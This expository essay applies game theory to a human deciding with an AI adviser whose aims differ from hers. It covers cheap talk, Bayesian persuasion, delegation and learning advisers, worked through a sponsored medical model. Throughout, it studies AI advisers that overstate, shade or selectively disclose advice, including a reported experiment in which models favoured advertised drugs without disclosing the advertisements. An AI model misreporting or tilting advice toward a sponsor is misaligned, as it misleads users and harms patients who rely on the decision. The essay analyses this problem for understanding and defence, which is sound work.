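# Deciding jointly with an AI that wants something different: what theory predicts

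## Who decides, who knows, and what each side wants

When a person makes a decision with the help of an AI system, the two may know different things and want different things. Game theory and the economics of information study how much the person can gain from an AI that knows more than she does but pursues a different objective. They also study which arrangement leaves her best off: advice without a fixed rule, advice under a fixed rule, limited permission for the AI to act, a shortlist, or a second AI to consult.

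*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a near-future doctor who consults a medical language model whose owner or sponsor makes one of the drugs. Other things equal, the model favours better treatments, but it also favours that company's drug. Parts of this have already happened with simpler software. Practice Fusion, an electronic patient records company, admitted to a kickback scheme aimed at increasing opioid prescriptions (Department of Justice, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*). An opioid maker had paid it nearly $1 million for an on-screen alert that prompted doctors to prescribe the maker's drugs (Covington, *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe*, 2020).

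A language model can lean this way even if no drug company built it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 12 models a set of 33 medical scenarios, with or without a labelled drug advertisement just before the case. According to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026), the models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of calls with the advertisement and 35.0% without it, and only 29.9% of the answers that chose it disclosed the advertisement. The advertisements shifted the models' choices among reasonable drugs, not toward unsuitable ones, so a doctor would struggle to spot the influence in any single answer.

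### The parts of a model

The *state* is the fact that determines which action is best. In the example, it is how this patient would respond to each drug. The AI knows the state, or at least something about it that the human does not. The *action* is the prescription the doctor finally writes. Each side has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every combination of action and state, with higher numbers better for that side. To say that an AI "wants" an action is shorthand for a statement about these numbers. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call anything an agent if it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal. They call this definition shallow, but it is enough for the theory.

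*Private information* is whatever one side has observed and the other has not. Both sides can have it, as when the doctor has examined the patient and the AI has learned from thousands of case records. A formal model must also specify the order of moves (who speaks, who acts, and what each has seen by then) and who can *commit*, which means choosing a rule of behaviour before the state is known and being unable to depart from it afterwards. An adviser that can commit chooses a policy for all patients in advance, while one that can't decides what to say to each patient after seeing the chart.

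Researchers disagree about which description fits a language model. Collina and colleagues treat releasing a model with fixed weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its responses) as a commitment. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, take the opposite view, that a model advises after seeing the case and cannot bind itself to a policy that outsiders could verify. Fixed weights do set a rule for responding to input, but the input can include text the doctor may never see, and the advertising experiment shows how far a little of such text can move a recommendation. The assumption of commitment therefore seems too strong wherever someone else controls part of the input.

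### Updating and equilibrium

Suppose that of every 100 patients like this one, 60 do better on an old generic drug and 40 on the sponsor's. A doctor who knows only this prescribes the generic to all of them and gets 60 right. She then consults a model that recommends the sponsor's drug to all 40 who need it and to 20 of the other 60. Of these 60 recommendations, 40 are right, so each one should raise her probability that the sponsor's drug is better for that patient from 40% to about 67%. This revision is called *Bayesian updating*. She starts from what she believed before and weighs each possibility by how often it would have produced the recommendation she received. If she always follows the model, she gets 80 right.

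If the model favors the sponsor's drug more strongly and recommends it to 50 of the 60 patients who do not need it, its recommendation is weaker evidence. Only 40 of its 90 recommendations for the drug are now right, or 44%. The generic is therefore the better choice even when the model recommends the sponsor's drug, so she prescribes the generic to everyone, and 60 patients again get the right drug.

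The meaning of a message thus depends on the rule behind it, and the best rule for the sponsor depends on how doctors read the message. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each side, in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. With the milder lean, the doctor follows every recommendation, but a sponsor that cares only about sales would then sell more if the model recommended the drug to all 100. The pair is therefore not an equilibrium unless the sponsor can commit to that lean. If the model did recommend the drug to all 100, the doctor would learn nothing and stay with the generic.

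### The running example and its two benchmarks

Gains and losses are easier to measure on a sliding scale than with two drugs. The standard set-up comes from the model of advice that Crawford and Sobel (1982) published as *Strategic Information Transmission*, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues use it in the following form. The state *s* lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely (a *uniform* distribution). One can think of it as the ideal dose, as a fraction of the maximum. The AI sees *s*. The human knows only the distribution. Someone chooses an action *a*, and the two sides bear these losses:

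- human: (*a* − *s*)²
- AI: (*a* − *s* − *b*)²

The human wants the action to equal the state, and the AI wants it to equal the state plus *b*, the *bias*. If *b* is 0.1 and the state is 0.4, the human wants 0.4 and the AI wants 0.5. Misses are squared, so one miss of 0.4 counts as much as four misses of 0.2. Unless otherwise specified, *loss* means the human's expected loss.

The first benchmark is *acting alone*. Write the miss *a* − *s* as (*a* − ½) + (½ − *s*) and square it. The cross term averages out to zero, because *s* is ½ on average, and this leaves

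expected loss = (*a* − ½)² + average of (*s* − ½)².

The second term is the variance of the state, which is 1/12 (the integral of (*s* − ½)² from 0 to 1). She can't change it, so she makes the first term zero by choosing *a* = ½. Her loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083. The square root of this loss, about 0.29, is her typical miss in units of dose.

The other benchmark, *first best*, is the action she would choose with all the information both sides hold. Here the AI knows the state exactly, so she would set *a* = *s* and lose nothing. If the AI were unsure of the state, the first-best loss would be above zero. In the running example, any arrangement can therefore reduce her loss by at most 1/12, and each can be judged by how much of that reduction it achieves.

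If she learns only whether the state is in the upper or the lower half, her best action is the average of the states that remain possible, 0.75 or 0.25, and her loss falls by three quarters, to 1/48 (about 0.021). *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under squared loss, the value of any piece of information is the variance of the state minus the variance that remains once she has it. If she responds optimally, this difference also equals the variance of her own actions, so advice that never changes what she does has no value to her.

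### Why advice should not hurt, and when it does

If she is rational and knows the AI's strategy, an AI with other aims cannot, on average, leave her worse off than 1/12 merely by talking. After any message, she can still choose ½, as she would have done alone, and she moves away from ½ only if the message makes another action better in expectation. So she does at least as well in expectation after every message, and therefore over all of them together. This holds for any size of the bias *b*. A large bias can reduce her gain to zero but cannot turn it into a loss. She may still do worse in a single case. If the state is 0.55 and the AI truthfully tells her it is in the upper half, she moves from 0.5 to 0.75 and ends up further off.

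Assuming that people are rational is a strong assumption here. Amin and colleagues study people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know when both rest partly on the same evidence, as when a doctor's own test results are already among the model's inputs. Suppose the state varies around zero with variance 1, and the doctor has one reading of it with an error that also has variance 1, both normally distributed. Her best estimate is half the reading, and her loss is 0.5. If the AI only repeats her reading and she takes it for a second, independent one, she moves to two thirds of the reading, and her loss rises to 0.56. In Amin and colleagues' model, a weak AI can make such a person worse off even when it shares only part of her evidence and has no conflicting aim.

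A human who weighs evidence perfectly still depends on three conditions. The first is that she keeps the power to decide. If the AI acts in her place, or an employer's rule obliges her to follow it, she can't fall back on choosing ½, and her loss will exceed 1/12 if the AI's bias is large enough. Delegation can still be worth it, because an agent needs freedom to use its better knowledge. Korinek and Balwit observe that this freedom also creates problems when the goals diverge.

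She also has to judge the AI's aims correctly. In the example of the 100 patients, a doctor who believes that the model leans only mildly when it leans hard follows all its recommendations and gets 50 right, ten fewer than if she had not used it. A payment she has not heard of, or an advertisement that the answer does not disclose, can easily lead to this mistake. Experiments are needed to find out how often people make it.

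The last condition is that she does not cut her own effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe an organisation in which an employee works to find out which project is best, while an AI finds out by itself with probability *E*. The better the AI, the less the employee gains from looking, and the less she looks. They ask whether people might in this way "fall asleep at the wheel". In the simplest case of their model, the employee and the AI want the same project, and effort costs the employee half its square. She then finds the answer with probability 1 − *E*, and the organisation gets 1 − *E* + *E*² of the best possible payoff. It gets the full payoff without an AI, 75% with an AI that succeeds half the time, and the full payoff again only if the AI is perfect.

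The employee herself is better off in this calculation, since her payoff minus effort rises from 0.5 to 0.625 with the half-reliable AI. The example is therefore only a limited objection to the original argument, because someone who decides on her own behalf and counts her effort against her payoff still cannot lose overall, though her decisions may get worse. The risk falls on people who live with the decision but do not make the effort, such as the patient in the medical case.

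### Four kinds of disagreement

The running example has a *constant bias*, meaning that the AI's ideal action is the same distance from hers in every state. Both sides want a higher action when the state is higher, which gives an adviser some reason to be informative. But Crawford and Sobel showed that advice without commitment then reveals only the range in which the state falls.

By contrast, a sponsor that cares only about sales has *a wish for one particular answer*, meaning that its ideal action is the same in every state. Real cases probably lie somewhere between the two. In Collina and colleagues' example, the model's objective includes the patient's interests as well as the sponsor's, and the biases of rival makers' models may offset one another. The advertisements in Omar's experiment mostly tilted the choice between acceptable drugs without determining it, but in four combinations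 of model and scenario, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

Often the options have no natural order, as with films or the several valid answers to an open question, so the disagreement can't be measured as a distance *b*. Instead, the two sides rank the same options differently. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that narrows many options to a few for a human to pick from. Unlike in the running example, the human has only a noisy sense of her own ranking, and the algorithm has incomplete information about whose preferences it is serving.

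*Unknown aims* are the fourth kind. They can accompany any of the others, because they concern what the human knows about the AI's objective rather than the objective itself. The doctor may not know whether the model has a sponsor, and its developer may not know its aims either. Korinek and Balwit list three possible failures: a principal (the party who delegates) may misidentify her own goals, convey them badly to the system, or get a system that translates them into the wrong actions. Collina and colleagues suggest treating the objective that comes out of training as a random draw, perhaps centred on what the user wants but with a wide spread. A recommendation of a high dose may then come from a high state or from a large *b*, and the human has to assign probabilities to both from a single message.

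### Where the theory comes from

Economists developed these tools for human experts and employees. Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* appeared in 1980. Research on advice split early into two lines, as the introduction to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied advisers who can withhold information but cannot lie. Crawford and Sobel, along with Green and Stokey in a paper that circulated from 1981, began the other line, in which advisers can say anything without direct penalty and nobody can verify their claims. In 2011, Kamenica and Gentzkow added the adviser who commits to a rule.

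The application to AI dates mainly from 2020, when Athey, Bryan and Gans put an AI into Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model of authority in organisations. The fit is imperfect because, as Korinek and Balwit point out, economics takes an agent's goals as given and looks for incentives to work around them, whereas the builder of an AI is trying to choose its goals. But the economic assumption does fit the doctor, who cannot retrain the AI and has to decide what to make of its advice given the objective it already has.

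## When the AI advises and can shade what it says

In the simplest arrangement, the AI only advises and the human decides. In the running example, the AI sends her a message about the state *s*, and she then chooses the action *a*. Economists call this *cheap talk* when sending the message does not itself lower the AI's payoff, the human cannot verify the message, and it commits neither of them to anything.

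Some of what a medical model tells a doctor is not cheap talk, because she can check it. The model may leave out a blood value that she can look up in the chart, but it gains little by inventing one. Other messages are not cheap talk because sending them has a drawback for the sender. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a paper on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning (training by reward), mentions messages that use up limited bandwidth or cause a delay. If the drawback differs enough between an adviser with good news and one with bad news, the two can send different messages, because neither gains by imitating the other. In cheap talk, only the way the human interprets the AI's messages can keep it from overstating.

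### Why full honesty is not an equilibrium

Suppose the AI reports the exact state and the human follows the report. With *b* = 0.1 and a state of 0.4, the AI wants 0.5. An honest report gives it a loss of 0.01, and a report of 0.5 gives it no loss. Overstating by 0.1 also benefits the AI in nearly every other state, so honest reporting by the AI and trust by the human do not form an equilibrium.

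She might expect this and subtract 0.1 from every report. The AI then does best by reporting 0.6 when the state is 0.4, or 0.7 if she subtracts 0.2. Changing the vocabulary does not help either. If a language has a separate message for each state, a human who understands it chooses the state that the message stands for, so the AI in state 0.4 can get what it wants by sending the message for 0.5. The AI can gain by misreporting in this way whenever its bias is above zero.

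A coarser language makes overstatement less attractive. Suppose the AI can say only "low" or "high", and the human takes these to mean the lower and the upper half of the range. She chooses 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". In state 0.2 the AI wants her to choose 0.3, which is much closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it says "low". But in every state between 0.4 and 0.5 it says "high", although the state is in the lower half. In state 0.45, for example, it wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25.

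If she learns of this, she will take "high" to mean anything from 0.4 to 1 and choose 0.7, and she will choose 0.2 after "low". The AI's best dividing line then falls to 0.35, and to 0.325 after her next correction. The line keeps falling by smaller steps and approaches 0.3. With the line at 0.3, she chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". This is an equilibrium, because in state 0.3 the AI wants 0.4, exactly halfway between her two choices, and so has no reason to move the line again.

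### Deriving the intervals

In every equilibrium of this game, the states that lead to the same action form an interval. If the AI can bring about two actions *u* < *v* with its messages, it prefers *v* when its ideal action, *s* + *b*, is closer to *v*, which means when *s* is above (*u* + *v*)/2 − *b*. The states that lead to *u* therefore all lie at or below this cutoff. Since *u* is the average of those states, it can't be above the cutoff either, so *v* − *u* ≥ 2*b*. Because any two actions must be at least twice the bias apart, only a limited number fit between 0 and 1.

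Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form for a much wider class of preferences and distributions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, used a counterexample to show that the original proof that such equilibria exist contained incorrect statements. They also gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The boundaries follow from the AI's indifference. Let one interval, of length *x*, end at the boundary *t*, and let the next, of length *y*, begin there. The human chooses the midpoints, *t* − *x*/2 and *t* + *y*/2, and the point halfway between these is *t* + (*y* − *x*)/4. In state *t* the AI wants *t* + *b*. If that were closer to the upper action, the AI would want the upper action in states just below *t* as well, and the boundary would not hold. So the AI's ideal must lie exactly halfway:

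(*y* − *x*)/4 = *b*, or *y* = *x* + 4*b*.

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one before. An AI that leans towards high doses can be fairly precise when it recommends a low dose, because it has little reason to recommend one dishonestly, but its high recommendations have to be vague.

With *N* intervals, the first of length *x*, the lengths add up to *Nx* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this sum must equal 1. The first interval has a positive length only if

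2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

Solving for the largest whole number *N* that satisfies this gives

*N* = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number.

For *b* = 0.1, the square root of 21 is about 4.58. Half of that, minus ½, is 1.79, which rounds up to 2, so at most two intervals fit. With three, the second and third would be longer than the first by 0.4 and 0.8, and those differences alone add up to more than the whole range. With two, the first length is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 and the second is 0.7, the same equilibrium that the step-by-step corrections approached.

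### What the advice is worth

Within an interval of length *x*, the human's expected loss is the variance of the state there, *x*²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability *x*, so the interval contributes *x*³/12 to her overall expected loss. For *b* = 0.1, the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. Her expected loss would be 0.083 if she acted alone, so the advice removes 63% of it. Her typical error falls from 0.29 to 0.18.

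Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, study a company's headquarters that relies on a regional manager with a taste for expansion, and they work out the same game for any number of intervals. The human's loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is her loss with *N* equal intervals. The second is the extra loss from making them unequal, which the AI's incentives require. The table applies the formula to the most informative equilibrium at several levels of bias, including the four (0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12) that Hasani Balyani and colleagues use in their benchmark.

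| Bias *b* | Intervals *N* | Lengths of the intervals | Human's loss | Share of possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.0308 | 63% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.0608 | 27% |
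| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0% |

The number of intervals is only a rough guide to the value of the advice. At a bias of 0.04, the AI sends the lowest of its four messages in one case out of a hundred. In the equilibrium with three intervals, her loss would be 0.0135 instead of 0.0132.

For small biases the loss is close to *b*/3. Halving the bias therefore roughly halves the loss, whereas a constant error of size *b* would produce a loss of only *b*², and halving that error would cut the loss to a quarter. A bias of 0.01 leaves her with a typical miss of 0.057, nearly six times the bias. She corrects for the AI's bias, so her actions are not too high on average. Her loss arises because the AI's advice has to be vague for her to believe it. If she let the AI choose the action, she would lose at most 0.0001, which is the basic argument for delegation.

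This vagueness hurts the AI too. Because her errors average to zero, its expected loss is always hers plus *b*². At a bias of 0.1 it loses about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if it always told the truth and she always believed it. The AI would therefore do better if it could commit to honesty before seeing the state. Overstating becomes attractive only once it knows the state and can choose its message for that one case.

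At *b* = 1/4 the advice stops conveying anything. The second interval would have to be longer than the first by 1, the entire range, which leaves no room for the first. The AI has the most reason to say "low" when the state is 0, but even then it wants 0.25, exactly halfway between 0, which the human would choose if she knew the state, and ½, which she chooses if she knows nothing. With any larger bias, the AI prefers that she know nothing, even in that state.

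When an AI has a bias of 1/4, she shouldn't believe anything it tells her, but it could still help her because it knows enough and its ideal action rises and falls with hers. If it set the dose itself, her loss would be at most 1/16, or 0.0625, which is less than if she acted alone.

The limit of 1/4 is specific to this example, where all states are equally likely and the loss is the square of the miss. It also scales with the range that the human considers possible. If both sides know that the right dose lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the range is half as wide and the limit drops to 1/8.

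### Why the theory gives only a ceiling

The *N* in the table is the largest possible number of intervals, but each smaller number also gives an equilibrium. With one interval, the AI's messages carry no information, which economists call *babbling*. The human has no reason to use such messages, and if she ignores them, the AI has no reason to make them informative. Babbling is therefore an equilibrium at every level of bias, even zero. At a bias of 0.01, her loss could take any of seven values, from 0.0033 with seven intervals to 0.083 with one.

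One good reason to expect the most informative equilibrium is that both sides prefer it before the AI has seen the state, as Crawford and Sobel showed under some further assumptions. After seeing the state, the AI may prefer a less informative one. For example, with *b* = 0.1 and a state of 0.4, the AI wants the human to choose 0.5, which the human would choose anyway if they ignored the AI. If the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium, the human's expected payoff rises as their preferences become more similar.

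Jain and Roy add a test from Chen, Kartik and Sobel called *No Incentive to Separate*. It rejects an equilibrium if the AI, in the lowest state, would rather prove that the state is lowest than send its usual message. At a bias of 0.1, the AI in state 0 wants the action 0.1. Babbling fails the test because it leads to the action ½, and the AI would prefer 0. The equilibrium with two intervals passes because the message "low" leads to 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is.

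Jain and Roy acknowledge that neither argument excludes babbling, and their own results fail if the two sides babble. The arguments are also less persuasive for a person and a software product than for colleagues who can agree on what their words mean. A doctor who distrusts every sponsored tool may ignore a model whose advice could have informed her. As long as she ignores it, nothing in the model's objective rewards it for being informative.

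The theory is therefore easier to refute with an adviser who uses too many intervals than with one who uses too few. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that an adviser who uses fewer than *N* intervals may simply be in a less informative equilibrium, but one who clearly uses more is doing something no equilibrium of this kind allows. The language models they tested used more than *N*.

### An adviser that learns from reward

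All of this assumes that the AI chooses its best message given how the human will read it. Training by reward instead makes a message more likely if similar messages were rewarded before. The condition 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1 limits equilibria, and a learning process need not end in one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* therefore overstates the condition by calling it "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed".

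In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) analyse a learning adviser in a version of the running example. The state takes one of *K* evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and the AI can send one of *K* messages. In the simulations *K* is 21, so neighbouring states are 0.05 apart. The AI uses a simple form of *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with one entry for the estimated payoff from sending each message in each state.

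In each round, the AI observes a random state and draws a message. The human knows the AI's current probabilities and chooses the expected state given the message. The AI receives its payoff, with some random noise, and adjusts the one entry it has just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × payoff.

The learning rate α is 0.05 in the simulations. The AI chooses each message with probability proportional to exp(entry/τ), where τ, the *temperature*, falls during training. When τ reaches its final value of 0.0001, a message whose entry is 0.001 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. The AI still picks some messages at random, one in a thousand by the end of training, so it never stops experimenting.

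When the AI has no bias, this process eliminates babbling. Suppose all messages mean nothing and the human always chooses ½. If the entry for one message in state 0.2 happens to rise slightly, the AI sends that message a little more often in that state, and the human's response to it moves slightly towards 0.2. This raises the payoff from sending it there, so the AI sends it still more often. In 1,000 simulated runs that began with babbling, the AI ended up conveying enough information to achieve between 98% and 99.5% of the possible gain. It never reached 100%, even from a fully honest start. Because any message might be an experiment, the human stays a little closer to ½ than the message suggests. The AI compensates by exaggerating towards the ends of the scale, which makes messages there less precise.

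### Why learning does not settle when the aims differ

When the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states (0.025 when *K* is 21), learning never settles on a fixed policy. Calvano and colleagues prove that any fixed policy it settled on would have to be close to an equilibrium, and that with a bias this large, it has zero probability of settling near one.

A biased AI has to group states together, so it has more messages than meanings, and some messages may go unused. The AI still sends them occasionally as experiments, equally often in every state, so they carry no information and the human responds with ½. With *b* = 0.1, the AI wants exactly this response in state 0.4, where the equilibrium with two intervals requires it to say "high" and get 0.65. Sooner or later it tries an unused message, finds that it gets a better response, and abandons the equilibrium. Economists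 can avoid the problem by assuming that the human would read an unused message as a synonym for one of the others, but here the experiments determine how she reads it.

The AI might instead use all its messages, with several meaning the same thing. A small accident is then enough to give these synonyms different meanings. If the AI happens to send one of two synonyms slightly more often in the higher states of an interval, the human responds to that one with a slightly higher action. The AI then has more reason to send it in the higher states and less reason to send it in the lower ones, so the difference in meaning grows.

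The proofs establish only that learning never settles, so Calvano and colleagues used simulations to see how it develops. With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, all runs ended in cycles. The highest states form one or more stable groups, and the AI sends the same message for every state in a group. Below these groups, almost every state has its own message at any given moment, but which message goes with which state keeps changing. In each of these lower states, the AI learns to send a higher state's message to raise the human's action. That message then no longer clearly identifies the higher state, and the AI learns to send a still higher state's message there. Eventually, the AI sends the message that originally identified the lowest state only as an experiment, and the human learns to treat it as uninformative and respond with ½. The AI then starts using that message in the middle states, and the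 rotation, which Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator, continues.

At each moment, the human knows what each message currently means, and below the top groups the messages separate the states almost completely. She therefore learns more than in the best equilibrium, and her payoff is considerably higher. The AI's payoff is also higher, because its loss equals hers plus a constant whenever she responds optimally. An AI that could calculate its best message perfectly would overstate until the human stopped believing the details. The learning AI always lags somewhat behind in its attempts to exaggerate, which benefits both sides.

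The size of the benefit depends on the details of training. Lowering the temperature very slowly led to full honesty in nearly every run when the AI had no bias, but slower schedules eventually reduced the AI's payoff when it had one. A developer who doesn't know whether the AI's objective matches the user's therefore can't pick a schedule that is best in both cases.

### What the learning result assumes about the human

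The human in this model knows the AI's policy in every round, including how often it experiments. She also responds only to the current message and does not try to train the AI by punishing exaggeration. Calvano and colleagues defend this second assumption with the example of Airbnb hosts, who receive the platform's price suggestions and are too numerous for any one host to influence the algorithm. In an extension, the human learns the policy gradually, but she must learn faster than the AI, so that in the long run her knowledge of its policy is nearly up to date.

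This seems a reasonable description of a host who gets a suggestion every day and soon sees whether the apartment is booked. It fits the doctor less well, because she may see few comparable patients and seldom finds out what the ideal dose would have been. A developer, meanwhile, can train on far more cases than she will ever treat. But if the model's weights stay fixed between releases, its users have some time to catch up.

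Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a human who lags behind the AI would learn less. The AI would adapt to readings she had already given up, and the cycles might grow or collapse into babbling. They have not tested this, but they cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides learn by reinforcement and still exchange substantial information, so perfect knowledge of the policy may not be essential.

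It is also unclear whether a table of 21 states and 21 messages is a good guide to larger systems, as Calvano and colleagues acknowledge. A language model starts with words that already have meanings, and training that changes one answer usually changes others too. They did run versions of the simulation in which each message has a natural meaning, either because the AI is penalized slightly for departing from it or because some of the humans take every message literally. The same patterns appeared, and the AI tended to use the messages with their natural meanings.

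If every human always took the messages literally, the cycles would stop. The AI would learn to report *s* + *b*, and she would follow. With a bias of 0.1, her loss would be at most 0.01, less than a third of her loss in the best equilibrium, so learning more slowly does not always make her worse off. But she would lose the protection that scepticism provides. With a bias of 0.4, her loss from taking the messages literally would be about 0.12, even if reports could not go above 1, compared with 0.083 if she acted alone.

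## When the AI's rule for giving advice is fixed in advance

An AI with a constant bias would lose less if it could bind itself to honesty before it saw the state. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies advisers who can bind themselves to a rule, which need not be honest. The adviser first publishes the rule, which gives the probability of each message in each state. Chance then determines the state, the rule produces a message, and the human updates her beliefs and acts. Babbling is no longer a danger, because the published rule gives the messages their meaning. But the adviser chooses the rule that best serves its own aims.

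### One yes-or-no question

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The same numbers can describe an AI that advises a doctor on whether patients need a certain drug. Of every 100 patients, 30 need it. The doctor wants to be right, but the AI wants her to answer yes whether or not the patient needs the drug. Without the AI's advice, she answers no every time and is right about 70 patients.

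If the AI told her the truth, she would answer yes 30 times. The AI gets more if it also says yes in a fraction *q* of the cases where the true answer is no. After hearing yes, her probability that it is true is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

She follows the advice as long as this is at least ½, which requires *q* to be at most 3/7. At exactly 3/7, the AI says yes for the 30 patients who need the drug and for 30 of the 70 who don't. She hears yes 60% of the time and follows it, although she knows that only 30% of patients need the drug. Of the 100 answers, 30 of the 60 yeses and all 40 noes are right, for a total of 70, the same as without the AI.

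The AI now gets 60 yeses instead of none, and she has gained nothing. She knows the rule, including that half of the AI's yeses are false, so she isn't deceived. If a yes were any more reliable, the AI could add a few more false ones and she would still follow its advice. A false no would only lose the AI a yes. The sponsor in the earlier example of 100 patients, 40 of whom needed its drug, could do the same if it could commit to a rule. It would have the model recommend the drug for those 40 and for 40 of the other 60, and the doctor would get 60 right, the same number as she would alone.

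At 3/7 she is indifferent, and the calculation assumes she says yes. This assumption matters little, because with a slightly smaller *q* she would strictly prefer to follow the advice. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) gives a general condition under which the way the human breaks ties does not affect what the adviser can get. With finitely many states and actions, it is enough that every action that is ever best for her is the only best one at some belief.

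Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best rule by plotting the AI's payoff against the human's probability of yes. In this example, the payoff is 0 below ½ and 1 from ½ upwards. A rule can raise her probability after some messages and lower it after others, but her average probability must stay at 0.3, where it started. A straight line from the payoff at probability 0 to the payoff at ½ has a height of 0.6 at probability 0.3, and this is the highest average payoff the AI can achieve. For other payoffs, the maximum is the height of the lowest concave curve that is never below the graph, measured at the human's starting probability. The AI gains from persuasion only if the curve is above the graph at that point.

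Oddly, under this method the AI's advice can become less informative when the doctor's aims move closer to the AI's. Suppose she worries more about untreated patients and is willing to say yes at a probability of 40%. The AI can then say yes in 9/14 of the false cases instead of 6/14, so she learns less from its advice. At a threshold of 30% or lower, the AI need not tell her anything.

### Why a constant bias leads to full disclosure

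In the running example, a published rule has the opposite effect. The human's miss *a* − *s* still averages to zero, so the AI's expected loss is again hers plus *b*²:

average of (*a* − *s* − *b*)² = average of (*a* − *s*)² − 2*b* × average of (*a* − *s*) + *b*²
= human's loss + *b*².

The AI can't change *b*², so it does best by minimizing her loss, which it does by committing to reveal the state exactly. With a bias of 0.1, this reduces her loss to zero, from 0.031 in the best equilibrium without commitment. The AI would commit to the same rule whatever the size of its bias, even at 0.4, where it could tell her nothing she would believe if it chose its message after seeing the state.

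Kamenica and Gentzkow show where the line runs between these cases. Their lobbyist wants a policy that is partly the right one and partly a fixed favourite. In the terms of the running example, the AI's ideal action is α*s* + (1 − α)*t*, where *t* is the dose it favours regardless of the patient and α is the weight it gives to the patient's actual needs. The same steps as above give

AI's loss = a constant + (1 − 2α) × variance of the human's actions.

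The advice also reduces her expected loss by exactly the variance of her actions. If α is above ½, the AI wants her actions to vary as much as possible, so it reveals everything. Below ½ it reveals nothing, and at ½ it is indifferent. For example, when she learns that the state is 0.2 above average, she raises the dose by 0.2, while the AI wanted a rise of only 0.2α. If α is below ½, leaving the dose unchanged is closer to what the AI wanted.

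The favourite dose *t* doesn't affect this comparison, because an extreme favourite lowers the AI's payoff a lot but by the same amount under every rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the all-or-nothing prediction fits badly with industry-funded studies, which often seem to favour the industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, the lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or real payoffs may have a different shape.

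Commitment can even hurt the human. Suppose an overcautious AI gives the patient's needs a weight of 0.4 and otherwise favours the middle dose, ½. If it advises after seeing the state, there is an equilibrium in which it says "low" for the lower half of the range and "high" for the upper half. In state 0.6, for instance, its ideal dose is 0.54. That is closer to the dose the human chooses after "high" (0.75) than to the one she chooses after "low" (0.25), so the AI says "high". Her loss in this equilibrium is 1/48, or about 0.021. If the AI could bind itself in advance, it would commit to silence, and her loss would be 0.083. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser never does worse with commitment than in any other communication game, but there is no such result for the person who gets the advice.

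### Many questions at once

In the case of one yes-or-no question, the AI keeps the whole gain. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask whether this still holds when there are *n* questions. The state is a string of *n* bits, each 1 or 0, and the AI sees all of it. The human guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point each time she guesses 1, whether or not she is right. It commits to the rule that is best for itself, and where several rules are equally good for it, Yachbes and Tardos take the one that is best for her. Let *R*₀ be her expected score without the AI and *R*max her expected score under that rule. They prove that

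*R*max ≤ (*n* + *R*₀)/2.

So the AI closes at most half the gap between her score alone and a perfect score. Since she can always get at least half the bits right by guessing the likelier value of each, *n* is at most 2*R*₀, and her score with the AI is at most 3/2 of her score alone. This is an upper bound on her gain, despite the word "guarantees" in the title, and the minimum score she is guaranteed is still *R*₀.

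For the proof, let *p* be the probability that a given bit is 1, let *P* be the sum of these probabilities over all bits, and let *M* be the sum over all bits of the smaller of 1 and 2*p*. *M* is the most the AI could score on average, because when *p* is below ½, it can get her to guess 1 with probability at most 2*p*, just as it turned 0.3 into 0.6 above. Without the AI, her expected score is *R*₀ = *n* + *P* − *M*. For example, if *p* is below ½, she guesses 0 and scores 1 − *p* on average, which equals that bit's contribution to the formula, 1 + *p* − 2*p*.

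The argument starts with an upper limit on the combined score of the two. If she guesses 1, the AI gets a point and she gets one only if the bit is 1. If she guesses 0, the AI gets nothing and she gets at most one point. Their combined score on a bit is therefore at most 1 plus the value of the bit, and their total over all bits is at most *n* + *P* on average.

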